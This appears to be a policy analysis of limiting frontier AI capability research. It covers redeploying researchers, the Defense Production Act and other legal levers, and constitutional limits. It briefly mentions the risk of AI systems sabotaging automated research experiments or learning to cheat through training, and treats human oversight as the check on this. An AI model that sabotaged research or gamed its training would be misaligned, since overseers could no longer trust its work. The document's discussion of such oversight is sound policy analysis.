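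## Can the government move researchers?

An AI company can switch most chips from research to serving customers within hours or days. It can reassign a researcher just as quickly, but the researcher may be bad at the new work, or may resign, found a company or go abroad. The government has even less control, because it can't order a private company's staff into particular jobs. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI's guidelines to include "plans to reallocate researchers" but doesn't say what those plans would contain.

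### How many people, and what they earn

Public figures don't show how many people at the leading companies do capability research, so any estimate is rough. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). These figures imply about 5,300 employees. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, estimates that 29 percent of the staff work in engineering, which would be about 1,500 people. Revelio's other two categories are sales and operations, so it isn't clear where it counts researchers.

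If a limit cut Anthropic's research from 60 to 20 percent of its compute, and its technical staff moved in proportion, about 1,000 people would need other work. That estimate is probably too high, because many engineers already build products or run services. If the limit covered only the 12 percent of research compute that Anthropic counts as AI-driven, the same method gives fewer than 200 people. Five companies of this size would release between 900 and 5,000 people. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how their human research staff is changing, which would allow a much better estimate.

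Anthropic's average works out at $1.28 million a year per employee. The 110 staff at OpenAI's British arm cost an average of about £2.3 million (roughly $3 million) each in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average was £1.1 million a year earlier, according to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article. About two thirds of the 2025 pay was in shares. The office also has sales and policy staff, and researchers are paid the most, so a typical researcher there may earn more than the average.

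At Anthropic's average cost per person, 1,000 people would cost $1.3 billion a year, about a tenth of the rental value of the chips freed by a deep cut at OpenAI. The $84 million budget proposed for CAISI would pay for only 65 of them.

Very high pay doesn't guarantee that people stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Some staff may also become too rich for salary to matter much. After SpaceX listed its shares, about 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune (2026). Someone that rich could afford to work for a public health agency, but also to retire.

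### Would a limit release people at all?

How easily the government can move researchers depends on how it limits high-risk research. If a company may not use AI agents for certain research, its human researchers become more valuable, because only they can still do that work. The company might hire more of them. Under a compute cap that leaves it a quarter of its research chips, a company can run fewer experiments and needs fewer people to design and interpret them. A plan to move researchers therefore works better with a compute cap than with a rule against using AI agents.

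Moving researchers also slows research less as AI does more of the work. Suppose research speed is proportional to *L*^*s*, where *L* is the number of researchers and *s* is the share of the work that people do. If half the researchers leave, research slows by 29 percent when people do half the work, by 7 percent when they do a tenth, and by less than 1 percent when they do a hundredth. The formula assumes that AI can partly make up for the missing people. If a person had to approve every large experiment, losing half the approvers could still cause long delays.

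AI is doing a growing share of AI research, though unevenly. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people given the same amount of time at speeding up the training of AI models, but it finds the evidence less clear for choosing which experiments to run. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. If they are right, moving researchers will soon do little to slow capability research, and the main reason to move them will be the work they can do elsewhere.

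AI will also do more of the work elsewhere. If a hospital gets a former frontier researcher, an AI agent might be able to write most of the code. The researcher would be more useful for deciding what to build, noticing when a test is misleading, and supervising the agents. These abilities are also useful inside AI companies, since the Institute for Progress wants the guidelines to specify how much human oversight automated research needs. An experienced researcher is probably better than a newcomer at spotting an experiment that an AI system has botched or sabotaged.

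### Which skills carry over

Engineers who keep large training runs going could move most easily to running AI models for customers. They know how to spread a model over many chips, write programs that keep each chip busy, and find faulty machines among thousands. That work requires the same skills, although memory is more often the bottleneck.

Work on cheaper inference could also be very valuable. If research were cut to 20 percent of compute, a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have about 1.39 million H100-equivalents for everything else. If they all served customers, making them 5 percent more productive would be like adding 70,000 chips, worth about $1.7 billion a year at October rental prices. Twenty engineers at $3 million each would cost $60 million. A company therefore has a strong financial reason to move researchers to this work itself, as long as the limit on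 research exempts it.

Applied development requires knowledge of the field as well as of AI. A researcher who has trained language models understands data, training and testing, but may not know which protein measurements are unreliable or how a radiologist works. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry. Most frontier researchers would need a partner from the field, who may be harder to find than the researcher. By the earlier estimate, using OpenAI's freed chips for a year on very large applied projects would take over 7,000 specialists. Even 5,000 people released from all five companies couldn't fill those posts, and many would have the wrong training.

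Safety research is closer to what capability researchers already do. They would work with the same models and much of the same code, and many of the experiments would be similar. Someone who has trained a model to solve harder problems could study whether the same training teaches it to cheat. But this similarity would also make it easy for researchers to continue their old work under a new name, and those who think the danger is exaggerated may do so. The government would do better to recruit from the 1,324 signatories of the July letter. If one in ten of them moved to government safety work, they would fill more than two thirds of the 184 posts proposed for CAISI.

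These judgements are based on what the jobs involve, because AI companies have never had to redeploy their researchers on this scale. The closest evidence comes from other sciences.

### How scientists respond to money

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied what it takes to change a scientist's subject. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants for this money whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

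He then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate the cost of switching. A scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to accept a project 30 percent different from earlier work. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the topic's closeness to a scientist's past research influenced the decision much more than the amount on offer. But Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

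The $4 million is a poor estimate of what moving an AI researcher would cost. NIH scientists choose their own subjects, and the grants pay for their laboratories, not their personal spending. A company can reassign an employee at the same salary, so the move could cost far less if the employee accepts it. The finding on closeness probably applies more widely, which suggests that AI researchers would move more easily into safety research or efficient inference than into medicine. The fading effect suggests that they might also drift back to capability work as soon as the money or the limit ended.

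Government funding can also raise researchers' pay instead of producing more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US survey data on wages to show that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is related to defence. This happens because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly. Ignoring these raises can make a programme look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it is, so one that seems to buy $100 million of extra research may buy only $67 million to $77 million. According to Postrel in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, engineers in fields with little connection to defence, such as mining, got no such raise.

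AI researchers are even scarcer than computing power, so the effect could be larger for them. While the companies were still hiring for capability research, a generous federal programme for applied AI would mostly bid against them. A cap would reduce the companies' demand for researchers, so the same programme could hire more people for its money. This is a reason to prepare the programme early but do most of the hiring after a cap takes effect.

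After Soviet science collapsed, a little money had a large effect on research. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, they needed three articles in approved journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who barely met this rule with those who barely missed it because one article had come out too early. Among scientists near the cutoff, the grant more than doubled publications. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998 to 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50 percent.

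The results for Moscow are more relevant to AI companies because scientists there had more sources of funding and better jobs outside science. The grant had no measurable effect on whether they stayed in science. Among those who stayed, it reduced emigration by 32 percentage points, but it had no significant effect on emigration overall. AI researchers have far better alternatives than Moscow's scientists had in 1993. The individual grants cost about $13 million in total, while a year's pay for 1,000 Anthropic employees would cost a hundred times as much.

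Western governments had a goal closer to that of an AI limit. They wanted people who could build weapons to do other work, and not to build them for a more dangerous employer. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12 percent of those with Western grants would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 percent of those without. The grants may not explain the whole difference, since scientists who disliked the idea of working in those countries may have been more likely to apply for and win them. The survey also measured intentions rather than actual moves, and Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey team out of its institutes.

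Congressional auditors found that one US aid programme had often paid scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons (Digges 2008). A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought Western grants had done harm by supporting weapons institutes. Grants for former capability researchers could go wrong in both ways, by training newcomers or paying AI companies for staff they would have kept anyway.

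### What could work within months

| Option | Could it act within months? | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Yes, it already exists | Low pay and rules on selling shares |
| Part-time reserve | A small pilot could | Conflicts of interest |
| Secondments from AI companies | Mainly at the Pentagon | Congress would have to extend the scheme |
| Higher federal pay | Bonuses could | A ceiling of $250,600 for most staff |
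| Limits on non-compete clauses | Unlikely nationally | California already refuses to enforce them |
| Immigration changes | Some could | Rule-making and lawsuits |
| Fellowships and project grants | Yes, if money is available and the rules are simple | Choosing the right people |

The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, in cohorts of 1,000. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants Congress to add $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary. That implies an average salary of about $150,000, less than an eighth of what an Anthropic employee costs. The programme could quickly bring in many capable engineers, but probably few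 frontier researchers.

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200, and even with bonuses, total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. The Office of Personnel Management could let some AI posts exceed that limit. The America First Policy Institute also suggests that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on special pay. If 15 agencies each hired 20, they would gain 300 people, enough to matter for oversight but too few to absorb thousands of researchers.

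Shares may be a bigger obstacle than salary. New federal employees often have to sell stock in companies that the job could affect, and usually lose any unvested shares. They can sometimes defer the tax on a forced sale, but still give up future gains. The institute's proposed Tech Force Reserve would avoid some of this by letting people keep their company jobs while working for the government up to 130 days a year, about half of working days. Someone still paid by OpenAI could advise on hospital software without much trouble, but shouldn't audit OpenAI's compute because of the conflict of interest.

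Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits through secondments, and the Pentagon has a scheme for borrowing them from companies. A company that couldn't fully use its researchers under a cap might be willing to lend some at full pay. Until Congress extends the Pentagon's scheme to civilian agencies, they would have fewer ways to accept these researchers.

The government would also have to reverse its own loss of scientists. Ginexi told a House committee that federal research agencies had lost 11 scientists with doctorates for every one they hired between 2025 and January 2026 (*Ginexi Written Testimony*, 2026). The net loss was more than 4,000, close to the highest estimate of how many people a limit on high-risk AI research might release. NIH alone lost 1,112. Researchers may hesitate to take jobs that those scientists left or lost.

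Limiting non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival, would change little in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and courts have long refused to enforce such clauses. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationally in 2024, but a federal court blocked the rule and the agency later dropped its appeal. Easier movement can also weaken a limit on high-risk research, because a researcher could leave a company subject to the limit for an exempt start-up, rent some of the freed chips and continue the same research on a smaller scale.

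If companies laid off foreign researchers on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, those researchers would generally have up to 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. A hospital or university may take longer than that to create a post, so the limit could unintentionally send researchers abroad. A longer grace period would help keep them, and the administration could change it without Congress, although the normal rule-making process often takes over a year. Most federal jobs require citizenship, so foreign researchers would mainly need jobs at companies, universities and nonprofits.

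Fellowships and grants could pay for those places. Soros's foundation paid its grants four months after announcing them because it used a simple publication rule instead of expert review. An AI programme could be as quick if it accepted anyone who had done capability research at a capped company for at least a year before the limit was announced. That rule would exclude newcomers. Paying a hospital or university to employ the researcher would keep the money away from the AI companies, though officials would still need to check that each host had a project worth doing. The grants should last several years, because a researcher who expects the limit to end within months has little reason to learn a new field.

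## What could the US government do under present law?

Existing law lets the government offer grants to researchers. Ordering an AI company to cut its research, or to give the freed chips to hospitals, would probably require a new law. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already make companies slow down, with little setup time. That may be practical, since auditors could check a simple rule quickly, but a company can refuse to follow a rule that has no legal basis.

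The broadest existing law is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The table groups the DPA and the other options by who has to act.

| Who has to act | Option | Could it limit research? | Could it steer freed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | Voluntary commitments | If companies agree | If companies agree |
| Nobody new | Federal purchases from existing budgets | No | Yes, for what the agency buys |
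| President or agency | DPA priority orders | Not directly | Yes, for national defence |
| President or agency | DPA allocation | Possibly, but largely untested | Possibly, but largely untested |
| President or agency | DPA financial incentives | No | In small amounts |
| President or agency | DPA voluntary agreements | Possibly, if companies join | Yes, if companies join |
| President or agency | Export controls | Indirectly | No |
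| President or agency | CAISI guidelines | As advice only | As advice only |
| Congress | Compute cap or research tax | Yes | Indirectly |
| Congress | Compute minimum | Yes | Yes |

### Which parts of the DPA are in force

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the Korean War, and the act originally contained seven sets of powers. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress must regularly renew the other three and has done so at least 53 times, but they lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

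Most of the remaining powers were due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress had extended the deadline from September 30 in a clause printed in the Congressional Record (2026), and the president signed it into law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In early December, the powers over priority orders, allocation and financial incentives were therefore still in force, but they would expire within days unless Congress acted again. Four sections never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. They include the section on voluntary agreements and the one that protects companies from liability when they obey a DPA order.

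H.R. 7688 would extend the other powers to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Priority orders

A priority order makes a company accept a federal contract and fill it before its other work. The government used such orders for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a health agency needed 10,000 H100s for a year to run an outbreak-warning system. A priority order would put the agency ahead of commercial customers such as law firms, but it would still have to pay about $240 million at October prices.

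The order also wouldn't shrink research, because ten thousand H100s are about 0.6 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the company could take them from other customers. Priority orders are useful for allocating scarce inference among users, but not for changing the total supply.

They also have to serve national defence. The DPA defines this broadly enough to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Outbreak warning would probably qualify, and so would repairing the software of water utilities. An AI tutor or a contract-reading service for small businesses would be much harder to justify.

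The DPA gives the government almost no power over researchers, because priority orders can't apply to employment contracts. It does let the government form a pool of industry executives it can call into service, but joining is voluntary.

### The allocation power

The broader allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities among different uses, as officials did with steel, copper and aluminium during the Korean War. In principle, a president could order every AI company to set aside a share of its chips for chosen purposes, which would amount to a compute minimum without a new law.

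Lawyers are wary of relying on the allocation power. Lawfare calls the act's broader powers largely untested and cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The law firm Jones Walker also calls that power largely untested. Both were writing about military AI, so the best guide for civilian inference or applications is the wording of the act.

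Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. The first finding might have been possible in late 2026, when compute was scarce. The second would be difficult, because the Pentagon can already buy compute and use priority orders to get it ahead of other customers.

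A president who wanted to limit research because it was dangerous would face a further problem, since the aim would not be to relieve a shortage. The Supreme Court has become sceptical of stretching old laws to cover new problems. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political importance. Moving half a million chips could well count as such a decision.

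H.R. 7688 would narrow the power further by letting the president use it only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. An allocation order could then serve only as a temporary measure until Congress passed a new law.

### The threat against Anthropic

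The government came close to testing the DPA on an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the DPA if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

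Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes a senior defence official on the plan, which was to use the DPA to obtain a version of the company's model that suited the military and had no safeguards. In court, the company could have argued that it doesn't sell such a product. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by Friday and instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition. Anthropic vowed to challenge that label in court. The episode therefore produced no ruling on what the DPA allows.

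Because of Anthropic's possible defence, the DPA is probably better suited to obtaining inference than to forcing a company to develop applications. A hospital that wants access to an existing model is asking for something the company already sells, but a new diagnostic system would have to be invented first. An order to build one would therefore resemble the demand for a model without safeguards.

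The threat also made the law more controversial. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the law against American companies would shatter its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute called the Pentagon's threats executive overreach and a signal to other companies. If a president interpreted the DPA to allow sending compute to hospitals, a later president could use the same interpretation to send it to surveillance.

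### A power to ask questions

The DPA also lets the government collect information about industry. In October 2023, President Biden used this power in an executive order that required companies to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under a new order, the government could ask the leading companies how they divide their compute between research and serving customers.

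Such an order would need no agreement on whether to restrict research, and it would help officials decide whether a limit was worth having. Companies would probably object to the cost and to disclosing commercial secrets, but a confidential report would reveal much less than a public one. The reports would be a weak form of the audited compute reports that Dean and Larsen propose, because nobody would check the companies' logs. The power to collect the information would also lapse in December if Congress let the DPA expire.

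### Financial incentives

Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production needed for national defence. Officials are using it for other industries. In October, for example, the administration planned to spend up to $150 million on oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

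A purchase commitment could suit an application with a clear defence use, because the government would pay only for a finished product. But the Congressional Research Service notes that purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for any one shortfall require an act of Congress. The president can waive that limit in a national emergency. The developer in the earlier example needed a promised profit of about $129 million, well above the limit, to take on a risky diagnostic tool.

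The money is also small by the standards of AI companies. The table shows how long various DPA sums would pay to rent the 520,000 H100-equivalents that a deep cut in research would have freed at OpenAI.

| Sum | Amount | Rental time at October prices |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for purchases and subsidies without an act of Congress | $50 million | 1.5 days |
| Most that the DPA Fund may carry over unspent | $750 million | 22 days |
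| The same limit under H.R. 7688 | $2 billion | 58 days |
| Pentagon's DPA request for fiscal 2027 | $30.4 billion | 2.4 years |

The last figure is only a request, and its main items include chemicals, critical minerals and missiles. Until December 11, the September funding law kept agencies at their 2026 spending rates and generally barred them from starting new projects, so an agency couldn't have launched a large compute programme in the autumn.

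In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects to Title III on principle. He argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Paying for general office inference would be a good example of this, though paying to repair power-grid software would be easier to justify.

### Antitrust and voluntary agreements

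AI companies might prefer to agree among themselves on how much research to do, since none wants to slow down alone. But antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, including agreements to hold back innovation. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. An agreement to delay more capable AI could look similar, although its purpose would be to protect the public.

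Encouragement from the White House would not be enough to protect the companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme to raise prices did not give the companies immunity. A company that cut its research independently or obeyed a cap set by Congress would be much safer, because there would be no agreement between rivals to challenge in court.

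The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow an approved agreement. An official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The government and the companies then draw up the agreement, and the attorney general must conclude, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. The antitrust defence doesn't cover side deals on prices.

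The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement to pool spare inference capacity for finding and repairing security flaws would be a fairly natural extension. An agreement to cap research would be more unusual, because it would restrict an activity rather than increase a supply. It could still help, since each company could commit on the condition that its rivals did too. But no company would have to join, and one that stayed out could get ahead while the others held back.

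This section of the DPA doesn't expire, so the government could start preparing an agreement whatever Congress does in December. The companies could also agree before a crisis on how to share the work of serving public agencies.

### Export controls and the White House Accord

The government can also influence AI companies without using the DPA. A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't require a licence. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result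 is a licensing system in practice.

The government can evidently change what a company sells within days. But when it orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can move the chips that were serving that model into research, which is the opposite of what the pacing proposals are meant to achieve. Export controls don't let officials direct those chips to a better use.

The government could restrict research indirectly by using export rules to limit who may work on a new model. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Using them this way would exclude researchers because of their nationality rather than the risk of their projects, and some of them might take their skills abroad.

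The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a gentler form of influence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Amodei writes that the accord also encouraged steps similar to placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

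These commitments cover safety checks but not how companies divide their compute. The auditors could still be useful later if the companies agreed to let them examine compute logs too. A company could similarly make a voluntary promise to offer hospitals more inference, but it would most likely promise what it already planned to sell.

Informal pressure works quickly because companies depend on the government for contracts, export permission and data center approvals. It also makes favouritism easier. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the June framework works, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats companies alike. The AI Futures Project sees compute limits as less open to favouritism than risk assessments, because a government could give a harsh assessment to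 a company it disliked, while a fixed percentage limit would apply to all frontier companies equally.

### The three federal bills

Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI in early December 2026, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how directly they could restrict research.

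The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would mostly require AI developers to disclose information. Under the version introduced in July, they would have to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally, and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. According to the Institute for Progress, they would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

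Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that was denied approval might still want to use the model for its own research. Unless the government also stopped that use, the bill could widen the gap between the models a company has and the models its customers can buy.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting research. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, which could be after companies had fully automated AI research.

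Transformer and the Institute for Progress describe no provisions that specify where a company must send the chips or researchers freed by a restriction. Congress could influence that choice by adding a compute minimum or paying for particular uses. It could also pass the restriction alone and leave the choice to the companies, as California's SB 27 mostly does.

### Asking CAISI to plan ahead

The government needs much less legal authority to plan a reallocation than to order one. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to issue guidelines that would set risk thresholds, recommend how to divide resources between capability research and safety, identify less risky kinds of research, and describe how to move chips and staff while keeping AI companies commercially viable.

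The institute thinks the guidelines are valuable mainly because they make the government and the companies plan for the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities. It doesn't ask either side to commit to following them.

Staying commercially viable is a serious problem for companies that have already promised to pay for chips. Anthropic's commitments due within a year slightly exceeded its annualized third-quarter revenue. If a limit made investors less willing to lend, the company would have to sell the freed capacity quickly and might not get a good price.

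A plan could reduce the danger by giving companies about a year's notice, so they could meet the limit mostly with new chips. It could also let them pass unwanted leases to smaller cloud companies or sell capacity in advance to hospitals and agencies. Promising to rescue any company in trouble would be a mistake, because companies would have less reason to be careful about the contracts they sign.

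CAISI could probably begin writing guidelines without a new law, since the institute sees them as an extension of existing work on AI thresholds and release decisions. But even the $84 million budget and 184 staff that the institute proposes would probably not be enough to carry out a reallocation. At the earlier estimate of six auditors per company, five companies would need 30 auditors, about a sixth of that staff. Other staff would have to set thresholds, test models and deal with agencies that wanted compute.

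The institute considers CAISI's independence and access more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and to place its own staff inside AI companies. These changes would help CAISI notice problems early, but CAISI still couldn't force a company to move any of its chips to other work.

### Property and due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. How much this limits a policy depends on the policy's design. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken farmers' property by making them hand over part of their raisin crop. A rule that made AI companies give the government free compute could face a similar challenge.

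A cap on research would be easier to defend, because the company would keep its chips and could use them for almost anything else. Courts usually judge such rules by how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of restriction it is. Chips that can still earn $12.5 billion a year have not lost all their value. A company could argue that it bought the chips for research, but that would be a claim about lost profit rather than lost property.

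A president who tried to take control of the chips without Congress would have a much weaker legal case. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire the following year.

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which generally means that a company must know the rule and have a fair chance to object. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. A published cap that applied to every large developer would be much less vulnerable to a due process challenge than a private threat against one of them. In an emergency, the government can sometimes act first and hear objections afterwards, but it should hear them quickly, because an AI company can lose customers after even a few weeks without its best models.

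Choosing particular projects would create more disputes of this kind. If an agency awarded freed chips to one hospital system for its diagnostic tool, rejected applicants could demand to know why, and the company losing the chips could contest the decision. Buying the compute through an open competition would avoid the dispute with the company, because it would have chosen to sell.
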